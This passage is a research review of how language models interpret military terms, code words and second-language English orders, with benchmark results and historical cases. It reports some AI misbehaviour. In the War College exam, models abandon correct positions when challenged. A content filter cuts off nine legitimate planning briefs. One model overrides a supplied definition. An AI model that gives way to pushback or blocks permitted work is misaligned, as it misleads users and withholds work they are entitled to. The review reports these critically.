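Among early language models, larger ones were worse at applying new definitions. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One winning entry, "Redefine", had 1,244 two-choice questions. A typical one redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit. People who checked a sample agreed with the expected answer every time. In every model family tested, the largest model scored lower than the smallest, and in more than half of the families the largest did no better than chance. The researchers attributed this to larger models having learned the usual definitions more firmly.

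Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tried the contest's tasks on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Most of the downward trends reversed at that size, but four did not, including the one for "Redefine". One worked example in the prompt stopped the decline, and step-by-step reasoning raised the largest model's score by about six more points. However, some of the questions were only loosely about definitions. In one, the model had to treat "998+109" as text and give the first digit.

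*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes the same problem in code. In its test, the first line of a Python program swapped the names of two standard functions, so that "len" printed things and "print" measured their length. Large models tended to continue the program as if the names had not been swapped.

Newer models do better. In the translation test in the previous section, three-quarters of responses used the supplied meaning. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, gave three models 30 questions about digital logic, seven of which redefined a symbol or a component. Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro each got six of the seven right, and Gemini 3 Pro got five. Seven questions are far too few to rank the models. One question defined AB as A + B, and both ChatGPT and Gemini used the ordinary meaning of AB. Another described a NAND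 gate that behaves like an AND gate, and Claude rejected that definition and used the textbook one. That might be sensible in an exam, where an odd definition could be a misprint, but units deliberately give code words unusual meanings.

Coded messages that read like normal language seem especially hard for models. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave models a key that replaced digits and arithmetic signs with other symbols, then asked them to do sums written in those symbols. In one version, "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4 and "France" for the plus sign, so 34825 + 6071 became a question about the capital of France. Each model attempted five sums ten times at each of five levels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

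| How the coded sum reads | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Unrelated words | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| A meaningful statement | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| A request for a long answer | 60 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40 | 94 | 88 | 40 |

GPT-4o always attempted the sum instead of answering the question as worded. At the hardest level it got most of the sums wrong, so the everyday meaning still interfered after the model had recognised the code. The figures need some caution because GPT-4o and DeepSeek r1, which are unrelated models, have identical scores at four of the five levels, and one set may be a copying error. All four models are also old, and o1, the best of them, was already close to perfect.

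In real orders, the words that follow a definition can also undermine it. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested this on Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, using 870 pairings of 30 common words. In their example, the prompt told the model to interpret "letter" as "mouse", then had it complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. On average, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59%.

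The researchers then inserted one sentence between the instruction and the test. A sentence that used "letter" for the animal, as instructed, changed little. The model went back to preferring "mouse" after a sentence that used "mouse" for the animal in the ordinary way, or after one that swapped the words in the opposite direction. A sentence that used the redefined word in its everyday sense weakened the instruction's effect but did not reverse it. Without an instruction to redefine anything, the same sentences made almost no difference.

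Officers could easily write such sentences by accident. An order might define GRANITE as the bridge and call it "the bridge" two lines later, or mention a granite quarry. But the experiment measured only which word the model wrote, and a model that writes "bridge" for GRANITE may still have understood the order. The test also used a single model and gave it no chance to reason before answering, so a leading model might well do better.

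### Finding the definition in a long document

In those experiments the definition came just before the question, but a mission's code words may be on page 30 of an order, among dozens of other rules. The nearest civilian equivalent is *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,899 expert-written tasks that depend on documents with new or altered information, such as the laws of an invented country. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, and the average was 17.2%.

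An answer counted only if it met every item on a checklist that averaged about 17 items, so a failed answer could still be mostly right. Of each model's failed answers, 55% to 66% ignored something in the document and at least 60% misapplied something, with many doing both. Scores also fell as the documents got longer. Missing information doesn't explain the results, because *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements its researchers examined to the task or the document. It also compared twelve methods of helping models with such material and found only limited gains over putting the full text into the prompt. The ten models are about a year old, and current ones probably score higher.

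One of the benchmark's tasks resembles military tasking. The model gets a software manual for an invented drone delivery company and has to turn an operator's plain-language request into a sequence of function calls. The operator wants drone D-998 to take hazardous cargo to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and demands a function that skips the safety checks, though the manual contains no such function. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it and wrote an alternative, but left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four requirements. An ordinary program could have caught the blank fields, but it would have caught the missing clearance only if someone had written that rule into it too.

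### What is known from military use

Engineers who work with pilots treat pilots' vocabulary as an obstacle. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is developing ARCADE, an assistant for the Air Force unit that experiments with uncrewed jets flying alongside crewed fighters. After a mission, pilots question ARCADE about what an uncrewed aircraft did and why. Andrew Heier, who leads the programme, says invented answers and bias are especially hard to deal with because commercial models "don't speak the same language as Air Force pilots". He also says his team has made advances on these problems, but the laboratory's account doesn't explain them or give an error rate. The unit has a prototype to test. Debriefing is a fairly low-risk first use, because a misread word produces a wrong explanation after landing, which pilots can check against the flight data.

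Starsage, a system made by the company Raft, talked by radio to pilots in flight during an Air Force and Navy exercise in August 2025, according to Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test*. The exercise included F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s. After pilots checked in, Starsage compared their reports with the day's orders and a simulated sensor feed, then announced that enough aircraft were airborne for the mission to go ahead. When the pilots later asked for a threat assessment, it answered with a "picture call", the reply to the request word described above. It reported a single "heavy" group of five enemy aircraft. "Heavy" here means a group of at least three aircraft. A human battle manager monitored each scenario, and pilots could ask to speak to a person.

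This was a more demanding use of brevity words than a debriefing, but the public evidence for how well it went comes from the company. Raft's chief executive, Shubhi Mishra, told Fox News that the system makes pilots' decisions faster and more accurate, but the article gives no figures for accuracy. Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025) relays the Fox report. In its account of an earlier exercise, Raft says that human operators found the system's speech "nearly flawless" over poor audio, but it gives no numbers, and clear speech does not show that the system interpreted words correctly.

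It is unclear how much of this involved a large language model. Raft describes its technology in one place as "limited-language, voice-activated AI" and says elsewhere that its wider platform combines limited and large language models. "Limited-language" presumably means software that handles a restricted set of phrases. Such software could suit check-ins and picture calls, which follow a standard pattern, but it would need a new entry every time a unit made up a code word.

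No one appears to have published an accuracy figure for brevity words, either for these two systems or for any general-purpose language model. A basic test would not be hard to build, because the official list is public and labels many of its meanings by type of operation. Researchers could attribute the same word to a pilot in one message and a gun crew in another, then count how often a model chose the right task.

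## How well do models score on tests of military vocabulary?

General-purpose language models now do well on questions about published US doctrine. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 92% right on a multiple-choice test published in September 2026, and a much smaller model with extra military training got 86%. Scores are lower when models have to write a long staff document. None of the tests measures vocabulary alone. They cover doctrine, equipment or planning in military language, so a wrong answer may come from a misread term, missing knowledge or poor reasoning, and the score doesn't show which.

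Several of the tests include fine-tuned models, which are existing models that developers have trained further on text of their choice.

### TRACLM and MilBench

In 2022, US Army analysts used a small language model called T0 to summarise documents from Project Convergence, a large Army experiment. It often did well but did poorly on text full of jargon and technical descriptions of equipment. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes a series of fine-tuned models, called TRACLM, developed in response.

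The researchers trained the models on about 4,300 unclassified Army documents. The first version learned from raw lower-case text, without the capitals that mark acronyms. For the third version, a larger model turned the documents into about 500,000 questions and answers, and the researchers mixed in 300,000 general ones.

MilBench is a set of five tests built to measure progress. In one, the model fills in the missing word in a sentence. In three others, it identifies how two pieces of text are related, for example whether one sentence follows another. The last has 577 multiple-choice questions from West Point courses and the Army's staff college, some of them old questions from an online study site. The software takes the valid answer letter that the model rates most likely as the next token, so the model can't explain its answer or point out that a question is unclear.

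On the exam questions, the three versions of TRACLM scored 31%, 58% and 70%. Each started from a better base model than the last, so training on Army text doesn't explain the whole gain. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has the same base as the third version but no Army training, scored 61%. Meta's Llama-3-8B, a free general model of similar size with no Army training, at least matched the third version, scoring 72.90% to its 69.93%. The gap is about 17 questions and could be due to chance. TRACLM had the higher average across all of the tests, including two general ones, at 69 to 63. More than half of that lead came from judging whether one sentence follows another, which is weak evidence that a model knows what a term means.

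The paper's best-known example is a question about which principle of sustainment matters most for getting Class III and Class V supplies to an advancing armoured brigade. In the US Army's numbering, Class III is fuel and Class V is ammunition. TRACLM identified both correctly. Zephyr, a general chat model with no Army training, explained Class III as "consumables" and Class V as "repair parts", which are Class IX. Zephyr's answer was fluent and would have looked fine to anyone who didn't know the numbers. A supply system that acted on the same misreading could send spare parts to a unit that was running out of ammunition.

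TRACLM also makes a mistake in the exchange. Ruiz and Sell credit it with "perfect recall" of the eight principles of sustainment, but it gets seven right and lists "awareness" where Army doctrine has "integration". Two specialists apparently missed this error in an example they chose to publish, so a tired staff officer could easily miss one like it.

Ruiz and Sell describe the tests as unfinished. Some exam questions refer to material that the test doesn't include, and some of the text in the other tasks is garbled. The models tested are also long out of date, so the scores are mainly useful as history.

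### EdgeRunner 20B

A year later, EdgeRunner AI reported that its military model performed about as well as the best general model. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. The company trained it on 1.6 million question-and-answer records that other models had written from military documents and websites.

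The company compared it with GPT-5 on four tests, in which the models wrote their own answers and another language model graded them. A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber questions from scratch. Three Army officers checked the other three tests, which were produced with help from AI. The table shows the results with both models set to medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a question before answering.

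| Test | Questions | EdgeRunner's errors compared with GPT-5's | Company's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | 27% fewer | Tie |
| Combat medic | 446 | 32% more | Tie |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 39% more | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% fewer | Win |

The company calls a result a tie when the difference is not statistically significant. With only 142 cyber questions, even 39% more errors could be due to chance, so a tie there means only that the test was too small to tell the models apart. Across the three settings for reasoning effort, EdgeRunner won three comparisons, lost two and tied seven. The paper's title claims "military task parity", but seven ties are not enough to support that claim.

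EdgeRunner's lead over GPT-5 on general knowledge is more reliable because the test is much larger, but the lead is small. For example, if GPT-5 got 20% of the questions wrong, EdgeRunner got about 19% wrong. Outsiders can't check how close 20% is to the real figure, because the company published only relative errors and withheld the actual scores. The company's software also generated the test, using a version of the process that produced the training data. The team used different prompts and removed questions that closely matched training records, but EdgeRunner may still score higher because the questions resemble its training data in style. The comparison also leaves out gpt-oss-20b before fine-tuning, so the effect of the military training is unknown.

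### SALUTE

The clearest test scores come from *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, September 2026), which gave Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, further training on US military publications and ten years of defence news. Language models turned 1,200 passages reserved for testing into 973 multiple-choice and 2,638 open questions about topics such as the purpose of a unit, the steps of a procedure or the significance of an exercise. Two-thirds of the multiple-choice questions come from doctrine and the rest from news.

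| Model | Extra military training | Multiple choice, % correct | Open questions, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 92.18 | 72.29 |
| Salute-LLM, 8 billion parameters | Yes | 86.02 | 64.51 |
| Qwen3-30B | No | 78.11 | 62.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 77.28 | 55.21 |

A grading model scores answers to open questions on correctness, completeness, relevance and overall quality, so a score of 72 doesn't mean that 72% of the answers were right.

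A model with military training scored nearly nine points higher than Qwen3-8B on multiple choice, while the much larger Qwen3-30B scored less than one point higher. When the stages of training were tested separately, the base model scored 72%. Training on raw documents alone raised that to 79%, training on questions and answers alone raised it to 80%, and doing both raised it to 85%. The model therefore seems to learn partly different things from the documents and the questions. A final stage, which taught the model to prefer better answers, added about a point.

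GPT-5 still made only about half as many multiple-choice errors as the tuned model, Salute-LLM. GPT-5's score may be somewhat inflated, because it also decided which questions to keep. It discarded those whose answer key it judged to be wrong or unsupported, probably including some on which it would have been marked wrong. Salute-LLM also had an advantage, because the same process produced its practice questions and the test. Five people from a defence company checked 400 of the questions and accepted them all, but a question could fail one of their criteria and still be accepted.

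### Exams and staff work

Two other tests from 2026 use newer models and longer answers. In February and March, faculty at the US Army War College, which educates senior officers, gave four commercial models the college's oral exam. The models answered aloud, without course materials, and took follow-up questions. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that all four passed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged an A, and ChatGPT 5.2, Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 each averaged a B+. The college also calls its test MilBench, but it is unrelated to the Army's 2024 test of the same name.

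The study counted ChatGPT as passing based on its combined grades, although a student needs at least a B in each of three categories and ChatGPT's marks included a B-minus. The eight examiners also knew that they were grading AI, and their standards varied. Even so, the results suggest that general models can hold a conversation in the vocabulary of senior officers without any publicly known special training.

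Some of the errors the examiners caught were wrong or outdated terms. ChatGPT described the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System as a current process for acquiring equipment, although the Pentagon had replaced it. Gemini called the Joint Warfighting Concept "multidomain operations", which is the name of the Army's concept. All the models also tended to back down when challenged. When an examiner questioned part of a plan, Claude replied, "Of course. You're right." This would be a problem in tasking if a model dropped a correct reading because a hurried officer questioned it.

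*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder skill on a larger set of newer models. Scale AI, which sells AI testing and data, built it around mission analysis, in which a staff works out what its orders require before anyone proposes a plan. The test gave twenty models ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and asked for a brief of up to 3,000 words. A language model then checked each brief against requirements written by planning experts, 1,257 in all.

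The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Claude Opus 5 got 56%, GPT-6 Astra 53% and Gemma 4 31B 38%. On average across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that combined several facts, and 33% of those that required an inference.

Misread vocabulary doesn't seem to be the main reason for these scores. About 60% of the failures were simple omissions, and fewer than 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements, though the method left 28% unclassified. Some of the omissions came from the word limit, since removing it raised GPT-6 Astra's score. Models did best on constraints and restraints, meeting 72% of those requirements. In US joint doctrine, a constraint is something the force must do and a restraint is something it must not do, a distinction that everyday English blurs. The result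 is mildly encouraging, but a model can meet many such requirements by copying the order's wording. Misreading a term can also cause an omission, which the benchmark would not count as a misreading.

Models also sometimes mishandle uncertainty. In one scenario, the intelligence summary attributes an attack to Iranian proxies with moderate confidence, and the benchmark penalises a brief that treats this as confirmed. Across all scenarios, models made about a quarter of the mistakes of this kind that the experts had listed in advance. The paper has no human baseline, so it is unclear whether a real staff would do better under the same conditions.

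A report from the field is consistent with the finding that planning is harder for models than terminology, although the quoted remarks don't mention jargon. After an Army exercise in Louisiana in April 2026, an officer named Bell told reporters that his unit had found AI useful in several ways but had not used it to develop courses of action (possible plans for an operation). He explained that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

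### Do armed forces need specially trained models?

In 2024, Ruiz and Sell argued that even the best commercial models would lack Army-specific knowledge because their training text came mostly from the general internet. The opposing view is that general models have since learned enough from published doctrine that they don't need special training.

Among models of the same size, the evidence favours specialised training. TRACLM and Salute-LLM each scored about nine points higher than a general model with the same base, and Salute-LLM also beat a general model nearly four times its size. But general models improve quickly. Llama-3-8B caught up with TRACLM almost at once, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, beat a specialised model published more than a year later. EdgeRunner 20B is the main counterexample, though the evidence for it comes from the company that sells it. Commercial interests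 may also matter for SALUTE, since Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence company, provided nearly all of its funding and some of its authors.

No one seems to have published SALUTE or EdgeRunner scores for a model newer than GPT-5, and the War College study and *MA-Bench* include no model fine-tuned for military use. No public test has therefore compared a current general model with a current military one. Judging by the trend, the general model would probably score higher on published doctrine if computing power were unlimited for both.

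Another useful comparison would be a general model with the relevant manual in its prompt. The EdgeRunner and TRACLM tests mostly measure what a model remembers, but a tasking system can supply a glossary along with the order. A glossary is also easier to update. If the Army redefines a term, someone can edit the entry the same day, while a fine-tuned model will keep using the old meaning until its developers retrain it or override it in the prompt.

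The Pentagon already uses general models for office work. On 31 August 2026, it made ChatGPT Mil available on its GenAI.mil platform for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*). This is evidence of demand for the models, but it doesn't show how accurate they are on military terms.

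Another reason to build a military model, besides vocabulary, is that a company's safety filters may block legitimate military requests. In *MA-Bench*, a content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's fifty briefs, including all those on one crisis. Without those nine, the model would have scored about as well as Claude Opus 5.

### Small models without a network

The case for special training is strongest for software that has to run without the cloud, like the entries in the Pentagon's drone contest. Security rules also keep some classified work off public networks, as FitzGerald and colleagues point out. A developer who has to fit a model onto a laptop or a vehicle can't choose GPT-5, so the relevant comparison is between a small model with and without military training. In SALUTE, the trained model made nearly 40% fewer multiple-choice errors than Qwen3-8B.

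Speed is a practical limit. On a MacBook Air, a light laptop, the company measured gpt-oss-20b at 23 tokens per second when writing and 365 when reading its prompt. At those speeds, the model would write a short tool call in a few seconds if it didn't reason at length first. It would take about half a minute to read a mission order of 11,000 tokens, although software could do that once and store the result. A powerful graphics card would cut the reading time to about a second. Cost matters less in a single vehicle but could add up across a whole force. The company estimates that using GPT-5 in the cloud to monitor incoming information every minute of the year would cost about $14,000 per user.

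A model that scores well on a large computer may score worse on a small one, because developers often compress models to fit by storing their weights less precisely, which can affect accuracy. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on 136 tactical scenarios from wars since 1945. It found that compression and missing information affected reliability, and that open models reasoned much worse when terrain was complex or the forces were very unequal. The EdgeRunner results already include the effect of compression, which is a point in their favour, but the test questions were complete and clearly written, and radio orders often aren't.

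### What the tests leave out

All of these tests rely mainly on American material in English. Park and colleagues acknowledge that theirs covers other countries' doctrine, other languages and classified procedures less well. Much of TRACLM's training text is also unlike the language of orders. US Army regulations made up 20% of it and technical manuals 15%, while field manuals made up only 7%. A model trained on this text could learn a lot about leave policy and truck maintenance but see few examples of how a platoon leader talks on the radio.

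The tests also ask questions instead of giving orders. A question such as "What does weapons tight permit?" shows that "weapons tight" is a term with a definition, while an order just uses the term, perhaps next to two others that the model also has to interpret. Multiple-choice questions are easier still because they include the right answer. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to battlefield decisions, with 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. But it tested whether 21 commercial models follow those rules, and a model that follows them in a test can still misread the code word that puts a rule into effect. Test scores therefore don't estimate how often a system would produce a wrong task.

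Language models wrote or helped to write many of the questions. This makes large tests affordable, but a model can base a question on a mistake or an outdated source. MilitarySpot's *Army Embraces AI to Speed Knowledge to Force* describes a doctrine test question that an AI tool based on an outdated manual. Only the person using the tool caught the error. If such a question reached a benchmark, a model that answered from the current doctrine would be marked wrong.

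Grading has similar problems, because a model that marks open answers may not know that one wrong word changes a military term, and may reward an answer for being fluent. *MA-Bench* is unusual in comparing its grading model with people. The model agreed with the majority of four military planners on 78% of the items where there was a majority. The planners often disagreed with each other, so human graders would not have settled every case either.

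Outsiders can't inspect several of the tests. EdgeRunner AI keeps its questions hidden for national security reasons, although American service members can ask to audit them. The Army wanted to restrict access to its MilBench data so that developers couldn't train models on the answers. Secrecy prevents such training, but it also stops outsiders from finding bad questions or seeing which terms the models got wrong. Scale AI published everything, including each graded brief, so future models may train on it. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* argues that proper benchmarking studies of military AI are scarce.

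For drone tasking, the biggest omission is that none of these tests reports a separate score for acronyms, brevity words or doctrinal task verbs. Manuals contain some brevity words, but if only a few questions covered them, a model could get all of those wrong and still score above 90%. Tests based on published documents also can't cover a real unit's code words.

Buyers could instead write tests for the way they plan to use a model. Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase (2025) note in *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* that benchmarks usually ignore the setting in which a model will work, and become less useful as models improve. They imagine an agency buying small drones that search disaster sites and take orders by text message, with most messages transcribed from speech. Testers would check whether the model identifies both the command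 ("make a left turn") and its details ("after 50 ft"), and whether it avoids impossible instructions such as flying through debris. This is much closer to tasking than an exam question is, but the sample commands are in plain English, so a military buyer would have to add the shorthand.

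## What happens when coalition partners give orders in English as a second language?

Non-native English seems to make language models slightly less accurate, although the evidence comes from civilian tasks. Spelling errors and vague requests do more harm than bad grammar. The tests don't cover correct English that the sender and recipient understand differently, a problem coalition officers know well. This can happen even between native speakers, as it did with the two officers in the most famous case.

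### One language, many versions

NATO has two official languages, English and French, but its forces mostly work in English. Crossey (2005), in *Improving linguistic interoperability*, called English the "de facto operational language", and *Interoperability Through Language* (2026), a paper on training Romanian cadets, still treats it as the Alliance's primary working language. So an order from a Lithuanian headquarters to a Spanish battalion will normally be in a language that neither staff grew up speaking.

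NATO member states compare language skills on a common scale, adopted through an agreement called STANAG 6001. NATO's *Language Proficiency Levels* (2016) grades listening, speaking, reading and writing separately, from 0 (no proficiency) through 1 (survival), 2 (functional), 3 (professional) and 4 (expert) to 5 (highly articulate native). A person's profile lists the four skill grades in that order, so an officer with the profile 3321 listens and speaks at a professional level, reads at a functional level and writes at survival level. A tasking system that accepts both voice and text could receive much better English from that officer by voice than by text.

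Speakers at level 2 can give straightforward instructions and directions. They can handle simple sentences, but their vocabulary may be "unusual or imprecise" outside common phrases, and their errors sometimes distort the meaning. At level 3, errors rarely cause trouble.

The standard defines proficiency as "unrehearsed, general language communication ability", so a high score doesn't show that an officer knows what "weapons tight" permits, and a pilot with level 1 English might know every brevity word. Scores also may not be fully comparable between countries. Crossey found that countries disagreed about what counted as a professional level, and that some relied on certificates several years old. He was writing soon after many eastern European countries joined NATO, and already saw steady improvement.

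Glossaries give these officers a shared vocabulary, and so does American doctrine. Angry Staff Officer, a US soldier with fairly brief experience of NATO, argues in *NATO Operations and the Unifying Power of a Common Language* (2022) that the alliance's land forces have largely adopted the US Army's "war language". If so, this should help language models, which were trained on a lot of US doctrine.

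Two armies can define the same word differently. In the US Army, to secure a place means only to protect it. NATO's glossary has long defined "secure" as gaining possession of a place, with or without force, and then protecting it. A Polish officer who follows the NATO definition and orders robots to secure a bridge may expect them to take it first. A model that applies the American definition would have them guard a bridge that the enemy still holds.

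Unit names can also mean different things in different armies. A British tank squadron is about the size of a company, while a US cavalry squadron is the size of a battalion, several times larger. The US Army's official history of the Korean War, in a chapter reproduced by Korean War Online, calls the commander of a British squadron a "tank company commander". To make the same adjustment, a model would need information about which army the sender belonged to.

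Armies also put different amounts of detail into an order. In Rasmussen's study of coalition planning, one planner says that a partner works at "a higher level of detail". The planner's own side might just ask for a "cut off", meaning that nobody gets in or out, and let soldiers choose the best position when they arrive. If a tool call requires a location for each vehicle, a model given the short order might invent positions that the commander deliberately left to the soldiers.

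### "A bit sticky" at the Imjin River

In April 1951, Chinese forces surrounded a British battalion, the Glosters, on a hill near the Imjin River in Korea. The battalion belonged to a British brigade under Brigadier Thomas Brodie, who reported to an American, Major General Robert Soule. War History Online's *The Miscommunication That Doomed the ‘Glorious Glosters’* gives the popular version, in which Brodie told Soule, "Things are a bit sticky, sir." In that version, Brodie meant that the battalion was in serious trouble, but Soule thought it was holding the line and didn't send more help. Of the 699 officers and men in the battalion at the start of the battle, 530 became prisoners.

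An exchange like this probably took place, but the wording is uncertain. A blog post, *More on That Sticky Situation at the Imjin River* (2016), traces the story to two British sources. One is Anthony Farrar-Hockley, the battalion's adjutant, who was on the hill and so presumably didn't hear the conversation. The other is Brodie's interview with the journalist and historian Max Hastings many years later. The phrase also varies between accounts. London Korean Links' review of Andrew Salmon's book about the battle, *To the Last Round*, has Brodie saying "It's pretty sticky".

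The official history's chapter on the battle doesn't include the phrase, although its author drew on interviews that both Soule and Brodie gave in September 1951. (The blog post wrongly says that Soule left no account.) The chapter does include other reassuring messages. On 24 April, Brodie assured Soule that the Glosters could hold out until a relief force arrived the next day. That evening, brigade headquarters reported that their position was "fairly safe", when the battalion was down to about 350 able-bodied men and critically short of supplies. The latest report the next morning was that they had "asked for some Arty [artillery fire] but OK".

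Soule said later that if he had known the truth on the 24th, he would have taken command and pushed troops through to the battalion. Brodie accepted "50% responsibility" for not making the danger clear. So there is good evidence that Soule misunderstood the situation, but much weaker evidence that the word "sticky" was the reason.

The generals above them disagreed about the cause. Matthew Ridgway thought the misunderstanding was between two British officers. In his view, the battalion's commander, Colonel James Carne, was given to "quiet understatement", and Brodie should have known to allow for it. But according to the same history, Carne gave Brodie a correct account and warned that his men couldn't hold much longer. James Van Fleet, who commanded the US Eighth Army, blamed the failure of the rescue on the strength of the Chinese attacks and a lack of reserves. Privately, he also blamed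 Soule for being slow to discover how bad things were.

A modern language model has probably seen "a bit sticky" often enough in British writing to recognise it as a sign of trouble. "Fairly safe" would be harder to interpret because it contains no idiom, jargon or error. Software that turned the report into a status entry would very likely mark the battalion as safe. To avoid that mistake, it would need other evidence, such as the battalion's strength and ammunition, or knowledge of how that headquarters usually wrote, rather than a larger vocabulary.

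### Misunderstandings in Afghanistan

The most specific accounts from Afghanistan involve interpreters, not orders in second-language English. RFE/RL quotes a man named Zurmutai, who said a translator wrongly told NATO troops that a camp of Pashtun nomads was a group of Taliban fighters. In the same report, McHugh described an exchange in which soldiers asked about security in a village near the Pakistani border and the translator didn't pass on an elder's concerns about the Taliban. McHugh said translators sometimes "just don't translate everything they hear".

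A soldier who knew no Pashto couldn't have noticed either error from the English alone. A commander whose order passes through a language model is in a similar position if the system shows only that it has accepted a task. The comparison is limited to that point, because the accounts are individual recollections of interpreting between two languages.

Cases involving orders between allies are harder to find. Crossey wrote in 2005 that language difficulties had put soldiers on peace-support operations in dangerous situations but did not seem to have caused any casualties. He also complained that NATO had done little research into the language people actually used on missions, which may be part of the reason so few cases are documented.

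### How models respond to non-native English

An early test found only small differences between native and non-native speakers. For *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) showed 124 people tasks along with the answer a model was supposed to give, and had them write the missing part of the prompt in their own words. The researchers then gave the resulting 12,519 texts to five models.

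Some tasks had an objectively correct answer. In another task, participants wrote food reviews, and the model had to work out the rating each writer intended. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Objective tasks, native | Objective tasks, non-native | Reviews, native | Reviews, non-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82 | 81 | 76 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 93 | 77 | 84 |
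| Claude Haiku | 87 | 86 | 75 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet | 87 | 87 | 77 | 79 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 83 | 82 | 75 | 79 |

On the objective tasks, native speakers had an advantage of about a point at most, which was statistically significant for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Qwen. On the reviews, every model did better with non-native writers. When GPT-4o misjudged a review, it guessed too high a rating about 60% of the time for native speakers, 70% for native speakers from Western countries and 50% for non-native speakers. Soule also took a message to be more positive than its author intended. The researchers suggest cultural differences as the reason, but they didn't test for understatement.

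They also told the models whether each writer was a native speaker. With correct labels, all five models did significantly better on the objective tasks for native speakers than for others. In this test the labels widened the gap, though a developer might expect them to help a model interpret a coalition partner's English. All five models are now old, and newer ones may react differently.

The study probably understates the trouble non-native speakers have. Participants needed English at the level of a high school or university qualification. The researchers also discarded texts whose writers had misunderstood the task or strayed off topic, and a real system would have to handle such texts.

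In a much larger study from the University of Michigan, *Lost in Translation* (September 2026), Zhou, Lin and Jurgens built a dataset called FABLE from real chatbot requests. They took requests in Chinese and had a model translate each one into several English versions, some fluent and some poor. The worst version of one request begins, "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". The dataset has 190,911 of these versions, and the researchers tested 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the same random sample of 5,000.

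The translating model aimed for a level from 1 to 4 on each of five features:

- content, meaning relevance and depth;
- organization;
- vocabulary;
- language use, meaning grammar and sentence construction;
- mechanics, meaning spelling, punctuation, capitals and formatting.

Another model then scored the replies from 1 to 5. It received a clean translation of the original request so that it could judge whether each reply met the user's real need.

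The researchers estimated how much each feature affected the score while holding the others constant. They left organization out of the main analysis because it overlapped too much with the other features. For each of the remaining four, a one-level improvement was associated with a reply score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, and content and mechanics mattered most. If every step counts equally, going from the lowest level to the highest on one feature would add between 0.12 and 0.42 points. Making the model ten times larger added about 0.21. A drone controller that ran a small model offline for officers with weak English could therefore lose quality because of both the model's size and the officers' writing.

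Content covers more than English, though. Its lowest level calls for ideas that are "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate", which would also trouble a human reader. Grammar had no consistent effect. When the researchers compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, using three models outside the group of 34, better grammar went with slightly worse replies.

Spelling errors in a request did not carry over into the reply, but replies to badly spelled requests were still worse. A well-written answer or a well-formed tool call therefore doesn't prove that the model understood the request. Vague, disorganised requests with limited vocabulary tended to get replies with the same faults, though this result also comes from the three additional models, not the 34. These faults matter more for staff documents than for drones, because a tool call has little room for style.

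FABLE covers only writing tasks, such as drafting emails and summarising arguments, so its scores can't be converted into a rate of tasking errors. A small fall in the average could come from many slightly weaker replies or from a few that misunderstood the request, and only a misunderstanding would send a vehicle to the wrong place. The non-native English was also machine-generated and based on only one first language. Human checkers rated 100 of the translations at an average of 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, so some meaning was lost before the requests reached the tested models.

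Another experiment separated spelling from phrasing more cleanly. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) asked six models to translate text and put errors only in the instruction. Among the realistic kinds of error, spelling errors reduced translation quality the most. Simplified phrasing typical of second-language speakers, such as "Make this text in" followed by the name of a language, did not significantly reduce quality. The choice between four ordinary wordings of the instruction affected quality more than most of the errors did.

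The spelling errors mainly affected how well the models followed instructions. The models might add unwanted text around the translation or write in the wrong language, but the translations remained good. In a tasking system, the same weakness could produce a call that the software can't read, which is at least a visible failure. But the researchers never put errors into the names of the languages or the text to be translated, and an officer could just as easily mistype a code word or a map reference.

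### Which problems the tests cover

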